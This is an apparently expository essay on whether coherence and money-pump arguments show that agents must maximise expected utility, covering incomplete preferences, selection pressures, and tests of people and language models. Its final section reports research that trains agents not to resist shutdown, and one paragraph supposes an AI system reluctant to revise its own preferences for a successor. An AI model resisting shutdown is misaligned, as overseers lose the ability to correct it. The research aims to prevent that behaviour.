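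Transitivity is also harder to defend once gaps are possible. An agent with complete preferences that prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, but is indifferent between $A$ and $C$, is easy to exploit. If its preferences are strong enough, it will pay a dollar to move from $C$ to $B$ and another to move from $B$ to $A$, then accept one dollar to return to $C$, which leaves it a dollar poorer. Suppose instead that the agent has a gap between $A$ and $C$. A commenter proposed offering it $A$ or $C$ and, if it takes $C$, charging it a penny for each step back up to $A$. Thornley answered that an agent that foresees this will take $A$ at the start.

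The commenter then changed the example so that $A$ costs a penny at the start. The agent still takes $A$, because it knows that taking $C$ would cost two pennies. If nobody were going to offer it upgrades, it would sometimes take $C$, so the agent is paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but the behaviour isn't dominated, because the agent never settles for something worse than it could have had. Pareto efficiency therefore doesn't imply transitivity here either, at least for agents that know which offers are coming.

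### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes Thornley's policy. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent must pick one that no available plan dominated at an earlier point. Petersen proves that agents that follow this rule are *invulnerable*, meaning that they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

Instead of full transitivity, the proofs assume only that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons includes a strict preference. They cover naive agents, agents that use backward induction, and resolute agents. Under uncertainty, the result for naive agents also requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

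Petersen also examines the worry that the gaps in such an agent's preferences will fill up over time, and argues that we shouldn't confuse what an agent does with what it had to do. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and picks one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go the other way. The case is harder if the agent meets options it had never thought of. For some such cases, Petersen proves that no filling-in happens unless new options appear, and that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much filling-in can happen.

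A critic in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this only moves all the filling-in to the start, when the agent picks its plan. That seems right about the agent's behaviour after it has picked. But its preferences may still have been incomplete when it picked, and it might have picked a different plan on another occasion.

### Gaps as a committee

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that changes something only if every member approves. Suppose a committee has two members choosing a pizza, one who cares only about having pepperoni and one who cares only about having mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse.

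Wentworth shows that a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. Each member has a utility function, and the committee prefers one option to another only when no member objects. The smallest number of members needed is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, and it is two in the pizza example.

In this model, having no preference means keeping what you have. Wentworth thinks this suits systems whose preferences depend on their history, such as financial markets. Who holds the wealth affects which trades a market will make, and traders won't spontaneously give their wealth to each other.

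Keeping what it has protects the committee from trading $A$ for $B$ and then $B$ for $A^-$. But as Thornley points out, it causes a loss when the last offer is $A^+$, because the committee refuses to trade $A$ for $B$ and so never gets to trade $B$ for $A^+$.

### Filling gaps by agreement

Wentworth later changed sides. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee would all gain by agreeing in advance to complete its preferences. They use themselves as an example. David and John share a pizza, and have these utilities for three of the toppings:

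| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

To see what an agreement can do, suppose they start with mushroom 25% of the time and anchovy 75% of the time. They then get only one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy.

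| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so both swaps fail | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Swap mushroom only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 | 1 |
| Make both swaps | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Swap mushroom always, and anchovy a third of the time | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

John would reject the agreement to swap only mushroom, and David would reject the agreement to make both swaps. But they would both gain from the randomised agreement in the last row, which leaves the chance of anchovy at 75% and replaces the 25% chance of mushroom with a 25% chance of pepperoni.

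This is the hyperplane argument with the agent's own utility functions in place of world-states. Each agreement is a point with two coordinates, one for David and one for John, and randomising makes the set of achievable points convex. The point for no agreement, $(2.5, 1.25)$, is a corner of this set, but other points dominate it. One is the randomised agreement at $(2.75, 1.5)$, on the edge from $(3,1)$ to $(2.25,2.5)$. The weights that support this edge are two thirds for David and one third for John. With these weights, mushroom is worth $4/3$ and both anchovy and pepperoni are worth $7/3$. A committee that maximises this single utility function has no gaps, because it is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni and prefers either of them to mushroom.

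Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any three options where the agent prefers one to another but has no preference between either of them and the third. If no such three options exist, they show that a utility function already fits the agent's preferences. They conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them in, and that avoiding dominated strategies does imply maximising utility.

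The argument has the same weaknesses as the hyperplane argument. It requires numerical utilities for each member, and it compares averages. If the pair starts with mushroom, the agreement leaves them with anchovy, so John gets a utility of 1 instead of 2 and will want to back out. If the starting pizza counts as part of the world-state, the agreement is no longer a Pareto improvement. The argument for constant weights had the same problem with the coin that picked the menu.

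Wentworth and Lorell list other difficulties. The committee's members might disagree about which offers are likely, or fail to agree on how to share the gains. The committee also looks ahead when it signs the agreement but not when it trades, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or evolution might choose its preferences in advance.

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the post considers only agents that turn down every trade that one of their subagents dislikes. An agent with no preference between two options could instead trade one for the other when it can see a better offer coming. Such an agent would trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, without completing its preferences. If the agent can't see the later offer, it never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

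Thornley agreed that a far-sighted designer might want to fill in the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, but added that this wouldn't always help. Suppose the agent must choose between $A$ and $B$. Half the time, taking $B$ would lead to an offer of $A^+$, and half the time, taking $A$ would lead to an offer of $B^+$. If the agent takes $A$ with probability $p$, its chance of taking $A$ when it could have had $A^+$, or $B$ when it could have had $B^+$, is $0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5$. Making it always choose $A$, or always choose $B$, wouldn't lower that chance.

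### Admissible options for an agent with gaps

Gaps can also come from beliefs. An agent may be unable to say how likely a state is, and have a set of priors instead of one. There are then two natural ways to define which options it may choose. Under *maximality*, an option is acceptable if no single alternative is better under every prior in the set. Under *E-admissibility*, which Isaac Levi proposed, an option is acceptable only if it is best under at least one prior.

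Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, show the difference with three options. The agent thinks that the probability of state 2 is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Range of expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| $g$ | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| $h$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin toss between $f$ and $g$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

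If the menu is just $f$, $g$ and $h$, maximality allows all three. Neither $f$ nor $g$ beats $h$ under every prior, since the expected utility of each can be as low as 0.25. E-admissibility rules out $h$, because under any prior either $f$ or $g$ has an expected utility of at least 0.5. An agent that ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the priors would choose only $h$.

The safe option $h$ is like the $(2,2)$ action in Demski's example. No single option dominates it, but a mixture does. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a 1984 theorem by David Pearce, by which any option that is not best under some probability distribution over the states is strictly worse in every state than some mixture of the other options. So if the coin toss is available, maximality rejects $h$ too.

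E-admissibility can also distinguish sets of probabilities that pairwise comparisons cannot. An agent that considers every probability from 0.25 to 0.75 has the same preferences between any two options as one that considers only 0.25 and 0.75, because an option that is better at both ends is better everywhere in between. But the two agents differ when the menu is $f$, $g$ and a certain 0.5. The certain 0.5 is a best option only when the probability is exactly 0.5, so it is acceptable only to the first agent. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that for any two different sets of probabilities, there is a menu of this kind on which the acceptable options differ.

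This suggests a way to extend the complete class theorem to agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose finitely many utility functions represent the agent's preferences between outcomes, as with Wentworth's committee, and the agent values mixtures by their expected utility under each function. We can then give each option one coordinate for every pair of world-state and utility function. The hyperplane proof works as before, so any undominated choice maximises a weighted sum of these coordinates. Thornley is right that the original proof doesn't apply without completeness, but a single choice by such an agent still looks like expected-utility maximisation. The agent's preferences remain incomplete, and the weights may change from one choice to the next.

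Even for one choice, the weights on the utility functions can differ from state to state. Nau finds the same feature in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, which drops completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's standard axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms give a convex set of expected utilities in which the utility of an outcome can depend on the state. At least one member of the set combines a probability distribution with a state-independent utility function, but ruling out the state-dependent ones takes a stronger axiom.

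### Opaque sweetening

The philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle about gaps in 2010. Suppose you have a gap between being a lawyer and being a poet, and an extra dollar of salary wouldn't close it. A fair coin will decide your career, and you can choose between two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No sweetening | Lawyer | Poet |
| Flipped sweetening | Poet + \$1 | Lawyer + \$1 |

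If you compare the gambles one state at a time, you have no preference in either state, so it seems fine to have no preference overall. But if you compare the chances of each outcome, flipped sweetening is better. It stochastically dominates the other gamble because it gives you the same chance of each career, with an extra dollar.

Pareto efficiency over world-states doesn't require you to take the dollar, since flipped sweetening isn't at least as good in every state. The extended complete class theorem gives weights that support turning the dollar down, but they are strange because they have to favour law if the coin lands heads and poetry if it lands tails, as if your preferences depended on the coin.

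Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you should take the dollar. The usual defence of turning it down is that you won't prefer the other gamble once you know how the coin landed, so you may as well defer to your better-informed self. They reply that such deference doesn't work in general. Suppose one gamble gives you a prize with sugar on heads and the same prize without sugar on tails, and another does the reverse. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know you won't be once the coin lands.

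They also consider treating a state as neutral whenever you have no preference between its outcomes, and letting the remaining states decide. This leads to a cycle. If $A^+$ is better than $A$ and you have a gap between $B$ and both of them, consider these gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $A^+$ | $B$ | $A$ |
| Gamble 2 | $A$ | $A^+$ | $B$ |
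| Gamble 3 | $B$ | $A$ | $A^+$ |

Gamble 1 beats Gamble 2 in state 1, Gamble 2 beats Gamble 3 in state 2, and Gamble 3 beats Gamble 1 in state 3. In each comparison, the other two states are neutral.

Francis and Gustafsson think it is better to look at the reasons behind your preferences. Neither gamble is better overall for fulfilment, since each gives you the same chance of being a poet, but flipped sweetening is better by a dollar. This is persuasive for someone who cares about a few separate things and can add up each one across states. Their direct argument for taking the dollar relies on transitivity and the sure-thing principle, so it won't convince someone who doubts separability.

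### Lederman's conflict with independence

When preferences are incomplete, independence can conflict with the principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman calls this principle *Negative Dominance* and supports it by pointing out that you receive only one of a lottery's outcomes, not the lottery itself.

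Suppose a consumer likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Write $(4,-2)$ for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer has a gap between this trade and $(0,0)$, no trade at all, and another gap between $(-2,4)$ and $(0,0)$. For gambles that change the amount of only one fruit, the consumer goes by the average. Lederman's proof then runs as follows, with all chances equal:

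1. A gamble between $(4,0)$ and $(-4,0)$ is as good as $(0,0)$, and so is a gamble between $(0,4)$ and $(0,-4)$.
2. By independence, a gamble among all four of these outcomes is as good as $(0,0)$.
3. Replace $(-4,0)$ with $(-4,4)$, and $(0,-4)$ with $(4,-4)$. Each change adds four of one fruit, so by independence the new gamble is better than $(0,0)$.
4. The new gamble's outcomes are $(4,0)$, $(4,-4)$, $(0,4)$ and $(-4,4)$. The first pair averages $(4,-2)$ and differs only in oranges, and the other pair averages $(-2,4)$ and differs only in apples.
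5. By independence, a gamble between $(4,-2)$ and $(-2,4)$ is therefore better than $(0,0)$. But the consumer doesn't prefer either outcome to $(0,0)$, which violates Negative Dominance.

The proof requires only these two gaps, not a gap for every exchange of apples for oranges. Lederman shows that a similar argument works if the consumer is averse to risk in each fruit.

There are three ways to avoid this conflict: denying that rational preferences can have such gaps, giving up Negative Dominance, or giving up independence. Lederman explores the last, and shows that Negative Dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance and with going by the average whenever all the outcomes of a lottery are comparable with each other. On this theory, the consumer can accept an even gamble between $(4,4)$ and $(-2,-2)$ but have no preference for one between $(4,-2)$ and $(-2,4)$, although both average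 $(1,1)$. Unlike someone with the Allais preferences, the consumer isn't trying to protect a guaranteed minimum.

Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They imagine a choice between a job that offers \$160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation and an even gamble between \$100,000 with 55 days and \$200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages \$150,000 and 30 days, so if you value money and vacation days linearly, you will presumably prefer the certain package, even if you don't prefer it to either package in the gamble. They think Negative Dominance gives too much importance to your overall ranking of outcomes and too little to the things you care about.

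That is a good objection if each thing the agent cares about has its own scale and the agent can average along it. But then the agent already values lotteries by their expected utility on each scale, which is much of what the derivation was supposed to prove. If the agent has only a partial ranking of final outcomes, Negative Dominance is hard to reject, because nothing the gamble could produce is better than what the agent would otherwise get. For that agent, a gap in the ranking is a reason to doubt independence as well as completeness.

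## Whether real agents are pushed away from dominated choices

Even if choosing a dominated option is always irrational, capable agents may still do it, just as people make mistakes in arithmetic. Thornley, writing as EJT, therefore lists "sufficiently-advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies" as a separate premise of coherence arguments. To support this prediction, we need to know which choices an agent will face and whether the process that shaped the agent penalised mistakes in those choices.

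### One real menu and many imagined ones

Demski objects that money pumps test an agent in games it may never play. According to *Complete Class*, these arguments in effect define preference as willingness to pay and belief as willingness to bet, although someone can believe that it will rain and still not care to bet on it. Demski accepts that some money pumps can arise in practice. If you prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry, you may keep switching between flavours and never get any ice cream, unless you notice that you are wasting time and stop.

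In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), a working paper that later appeared as *Actualist rationality* (2011), the economist Charles Manski argues that advice should help an agent do well in the choice it actually faces. On his view, if the agent has no probabilities, the only rule that everyone should accept is not to choose a dominated option. If it has probabilities and wants to use them, it should also avoid stochastically dominated options. Any further rule is optional, so the agent may maximise expected utility, but it may just as well maximise its median result.

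Manski recommends that an agent that knows more choices are coming plan for all of them together. He calls the process in the usual money pump "strangely memoriless and myopic", because the victim forgets each trade and never expects another.

One of his examples is a farmer with three fields. The farmer can plant corn or soy in the first, plant soy in the second or leave it fallow, and plant corn in the third or leave it fallow. Corn earns 2 per field if conditions favour corn and loses 1 if they favour soy. Soy does the reverse, and a fallow field earns nothing. These are the total profits:

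| Plan for the three fields | Conditions favour corn | Conditions favour soy |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, fallow, corn | 4 | −2 |
| Corn, soy, corn | 3 | 0 |
| Soy, soy, corn | 0 | 3 |
| Soy, soy, fallow | −2 | 4 |
| Corn, soy, fallow | 1 | 1 |
| Soy, fallow, corn | 1 | 1 |
| Corn, fallow, fallow | 2 | −1 |
| Soy, fallow, fallow | −1 | 2 |

The second plan dominates "corn, fallow, fallow", and the third dominates "soy, fallow, fallow". Manski accepts the other six, including the two intransitive plans that earn 1 in both cases. For example, "corn, soy, fallow" means choosing corn over soy, soy over fallow, and fallow over corn. Manski sees nothing wrong with this intransitivity, because these two plans are the only ones that guarantee a profit.

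Demski shares much of Manski's view but thinks he was wrong to dismiss the complete class theorem as one more bad argument. The farmer's example supports Demski. Suppose the farmer can divide the first field equally between corn and soy. Doing so, and planting soy in the second field and corn in the third, gives a total profit of 1.5 in both cases, which dominates both intransitive plans. Only the first four plans in the table are still undominated, and each follows a consistent ranking of corn, soy and fallow by expected profit. The farmer can actually choose this better plan, so pointing it out meets Manski's own standard.

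The improvement is available because the farmer faces all three menus. A farmer with only the first field can plant either crop without choosing a dominated option. Now suppose the farmer knows that they will get one of the three fields, each equally likely, and must decide in advance what to plant in each. As when a coin picks the menu, some plans are dominated only if the farmer averages over the fields. With averaging and mixing, half of the eight plans are ruled out, and the same four remain.

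Manski points out that automation often involves deciding in advance, as when someone programs an industrial robot or a trading system for situations that may never arise. The designers of such systems may also know roughly how often each situation occurs. Requiring consistency across menus is therefore better justified for them than for someone making a single decision.

### Many small bets

Armstrong gives a reason why an agent might come to behave like an expected-utility maximiser without accepting independence. In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, the agent has a utility scale but may also care about how widely a gamble's results are spread. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. Armstrong replaces independence with two conditions:

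- The agent isn't risk-loving. It never prefers a gamble with a positive average to getting that average for certain.
- If a gamble's spread is small enough compared with its average, the agent finds it nearly as good as the average for certain. More exactly, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that any gamble with average $\mu>0$ and standard deviation below $\delta\mu$ is better than a certain $(1-\varepsilon)\mu$.

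Suppose the agent will face $n$ independent bets, each with an average gain of $\beta>0$ and a standard deviation below $K$.

1. Taking every bet gives an average total of $n\beta$. Gains and losses partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is below $K\sqrt n$.
2. The average grows faster than the spread. Once $n$ is larger than $(K/\beta\delta)^2$, the standard deviation is below $\delta n\beta$, so the agent prefers taking every bet to a certain $(1-\varepsilon)n\beta$.
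3. If the agent refuses more than $\varepsilon n$ of the bets, the rest have an average total below $(1-\varepsilon)n\beta$. The agent isn't risk-loving, so it likes them no better than that average for certain.
4. The agent therefore prefers taking every bet to refusing more than a share $\varepsilon$ of them.

The risk-weighted agent that squares probabilities satisfies both conditions. Suppose each bet is equally likely to win 1.5 or lose 1:

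| Bets taken together | Average total | Agent's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.375 |
| 7 | 1.75 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 25 | 17.96 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,429.5 |

The agent turns down any package of up to seven bets, but accepts a package of eight. It values a package of 10,000 bets at less than 3% below the package's average payoff. It still violates independence, but here it accepts the same bets as an expected-utility maximiser.

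This works only if the agent considers the bets together. If it judges each one separately, it will refuse all 10,000. Refusing them isn't a dominated choice, because they might all lose, so Pareto efficiency gives the agent no reason to group them. The bets must also be independent. If a single coin toss decides 100 of them, the agent values the package at −37.5. Because the argument takes probabilities as given, it doesn't show that an agent will use constant weights for states whose chances it doesn't know.

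Rare decisions with enormous stakes are another exception, because no number of small bets can average them out. Armstrong's follow-up post, *In conclusion*, gives the example of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment and is almost certainly lying. An agent that will meet only one such stranger can't rely on averages. Armstrong would penalise very large standard deviations in such cases, and regards expected utility as one option among others.

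Readers of the original post disagreed about what it implies for the Allais preferences. One argued that subjects in those experiments choose once and lose nothing, and that they would return to expected utility if they faced many lotteries. Another replied that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had used money pumps on real gamblers in Las Vegas and taken money from them, and that one of Lichtenstein's subjects refused to change his preferences even after hearing how the pump worked. So some people do lose money to money pumps, at least when an experimenter sets one up.

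### The costs of being consistent

Developers work hard to make AI systems capable, and customers drop the less capable ones. This pressure probably removes many serious mistakes, but not necessarily every dominated choice.

A money pump needs someone to run it who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right goods to trade. Such a person usually has easier methods, such as lying to the agent, threatening it, or exploiting better knowledge of what the goods are worth. These methods also work on an agent that maximises expected utility, so satisfying the axioms gives less protection than it seems to.

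Some successful organisations don't satisfy the axioms. Suppose three directors of a company rank three projects, from best to worst, as $X,Y,Z$, as $Y,Z,X$ and as $Z,X,Y$. By majority vote, the board prefers $X$ to $Y$, $Y$ to $Z$, and $Z$ to $X$. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, presumably because cycles rarely harm them much or because voting has other advantages.

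Consistency also takes computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the world define more than a billion world-states, and a complete policy must cover every observation the agent could make. At this level of detail, finding the option with the highest expected utility is intractable in general. An agent that always acts as if it had done the calculation, without doing it, must have solved the same problem in some other way.

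An agent can save effort by treating similar situations alike. A farmer who ignores clover doesn't have to look for it, but gives up a policy that could do better in both kinds of field. If looking for clover takes more effort than the extra apples are worth, ignoring it isn't a mistake, because the effort counts as part of the outcome. Otherwise the farmer is choosing a dominated policy, though it may still be sensible to work on some larger problem first.

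An agent with inconsistent preferences also may not want to fix them. Suppose an AI system prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, and is designing its successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, the system has to change at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers $A$ to $C$, it will pay to exchange $C$ for $A$, which the original system regards as paying to make things worse.

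These considerations support the weaker prediction that capable agents will tend to avoid dominated choices that come up often, cause large losses and are easy to detect. Such agents may behave roughly like expected-utility maximisers in familiar situations but not elsewhere.

### What selection favours

Wentworth thinks the theorems should help explain why certain kinds of agents arise. *Selection Theorems* uses its title for results about which kinds of agents we should expect from natural selection, machine-learning training, or competition for profit. If one strategy dominates another, we should expect selection to favour the dominant one, all else equal. Wentworth counts coherence theorems as early selection theorems, but says neither their assumptions nor their conclusions have quite the right form for real agents.

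The "all else equal" condition matters because selection depends on how well agents do in the situations that actually occur. Suppose a dominated choice loses 10% of an agent's payoff, but only in one situation in a million. Correcting it would raise the agent's average payoff by one part in ten million, and even a small drawback to the correction could outweigh that gain. Selection may also favour something other than what the agent wants. Evolution favours animals that leave more descendants, so it has no tendency to remove a choice that makes an animal less comfortable without reducing its number of descendants.

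In a second essay, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (johnswentworth, 2021), Wentworth argues that showing a strategy is optimal isn't enough to show that selection will produce it. Natural selection works by small mutations, and the usual way of training neural networks works by small numerical adjustments, so both are unlikely to find an excellent design if everything similar to it performs badly. They also test designs on a limited sample of situations, which favours designs that still work when conditions change slightly. A strategy that is a little worse but tolerates small changes may therefore be selected over the optimal one.

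He also points out that coherence theorems give utilities only to outcomes an agent can bet on. People care about many things that nobody could settle a bet about, so these theorems don't describe human goals well.

Financial markets come closer to the theorems' assumptions. Someone who prices stock options more accurately can immediately earn higher returns, and traders who have done this repeatedly control more of the money. As johnswentworth notes, we can calculate the market's implied probabilities from option prices.

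Training an AI system on a wide range of tasks can create similar pressure. If the developers score every result with a single number, the system with the best average score applies the same standard to all the tasks that training covers. But the score already ranks every possible result, so the developers have built completeness into the training instead of deriving it.

### Experiments on people

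Most experiments on expected utility test independence and assume that subjects satisfy the other axioms. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms together in *Ever Since Allais*. Their subjects were 168 undergraduates at two Californian universities, who each made 50 decisions. In each decision, the subject divided a budget among three securities, one for each of three equally likely states. A security paid one token if its state occurred, and prices varied between decisions. At the end, a computer picked one of the subject's 50 decisions to determine the payment.

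The researchers measured consistency by how much of the budget a subject seemed to waste. A score of 0.95 means that the subject's choices become consistent if we compare each one only with alternatives that cost at most 95% of the budget. They calculated scores for three increasingly strict standards:

| Standard | Perfect score | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The choices fit some complete and transitive ranking | 16.1% | 63.1% |
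| The ranking also respects stochastic dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| The ranking also fits expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

The average score was 0.875 for the second standard, ordering and dominance, and 0.852 for the third, which adds independence. Adding independence therefore increased the average shortfall by only 2.3 percentage points, from 12.5% to 14.8%. For 143 of the 168 subjects (85.1%), the shortfall on ordering and dominance was larger than the increase from adding independence.

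In a simpler case, two states are equally likely, and tokens for the first state cost 1 each while tokens for the second cost 2. Someone who buys one token for the first state and two for the second spends 5. Buying two for the first and one for the second gives the same chance of each payoff and costs only 4, so the first purchase violates stochastic dominance. It is still admissible, because it pays more if the second state occurs. The experiment therefore shows that people violate stochastic dominance, which is a stronger requirement than Pareto efficiency over world-states.

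Dembo and colleagues checked whether independence did well only because it came last, after the other axioms had already accounted for most of the errors. They simulated subjects who chose at random but respected stochastic dominance perfectly. Only slightly more than 20% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility, so respecting dominance doesn't guarantee a high score.

For most subjects, then, theories like Buchak's, which drop independence but keep stochastic dominance, can explain only slightly more than expected utility can. The results also count against the prediction, which Manski discusses but doesn't endorse, that real people respect dominance even if they don't maximise expected utility.

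### Tests of AI systems

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models with choice experiments designed to test transitivity in people. The models generally satisfied transitivity. The only violations came from versions that Meta had trained further for conversation or following instructions, so training that makes a model more useful doesn't always make its choices more consistent.

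*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on twelve sets of moral dilemmas, which varied in severity and presentation order. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. No model's choices did so on all twelve sets, and the models rarely chose the same side of a dilemma at least nine times out of ten.

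There is some evidence that greater capability makes models more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work that found widespread violations of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but substantially fewer when models did extra reasoning before answering. It also cites a finding that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, though sometimes with unappealing goals.

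*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found nearly perfect completeness in most of the models it tested, and top scores for continuity where it could measure that. The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option to a menu shouldn't change how an agent chooses between the others. This condition is different from the independence axiom that Demski hoped to derive. The continuity scores are weak evidence, since finitely many choices can't reveal a violation.

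*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests completeness by having a model choose between two options, then repeating the question with the options in reverse order. A model with a preferential gap between the options could still pass if it habitually picked the same one. For continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to act as money-maximising agents, so those tests measure how well a model can play an expected-value maximiser, not whether its own preferences satisfy the axioms.

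Researchers have also trained agents to have incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who want AI agents that don't resist being shut down. Their agents should prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent has no preference for staying switched on longer, and should choose at random among the available lengths.

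Cullen and colleagues designed a reward function to produce this behaviour and used it to train agents in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares. An agent could make an episode last longer by moving onto a button. The trained agents scored close to the maximum for both usefulness and neutrality between lengths. The usefulness score measures performance relative to the length of the episode, so an agent can score well even if it often passes up a longer episode in which it could have achieved more. That suits the purpose of the training, but a high score doesn't show that the agent would do as well by a standard that compares episodes of different lengths. In these simple environments, training for good performance didn't force the agents to have complete preferences, because the developers chose a reward that favoured gaps in them.
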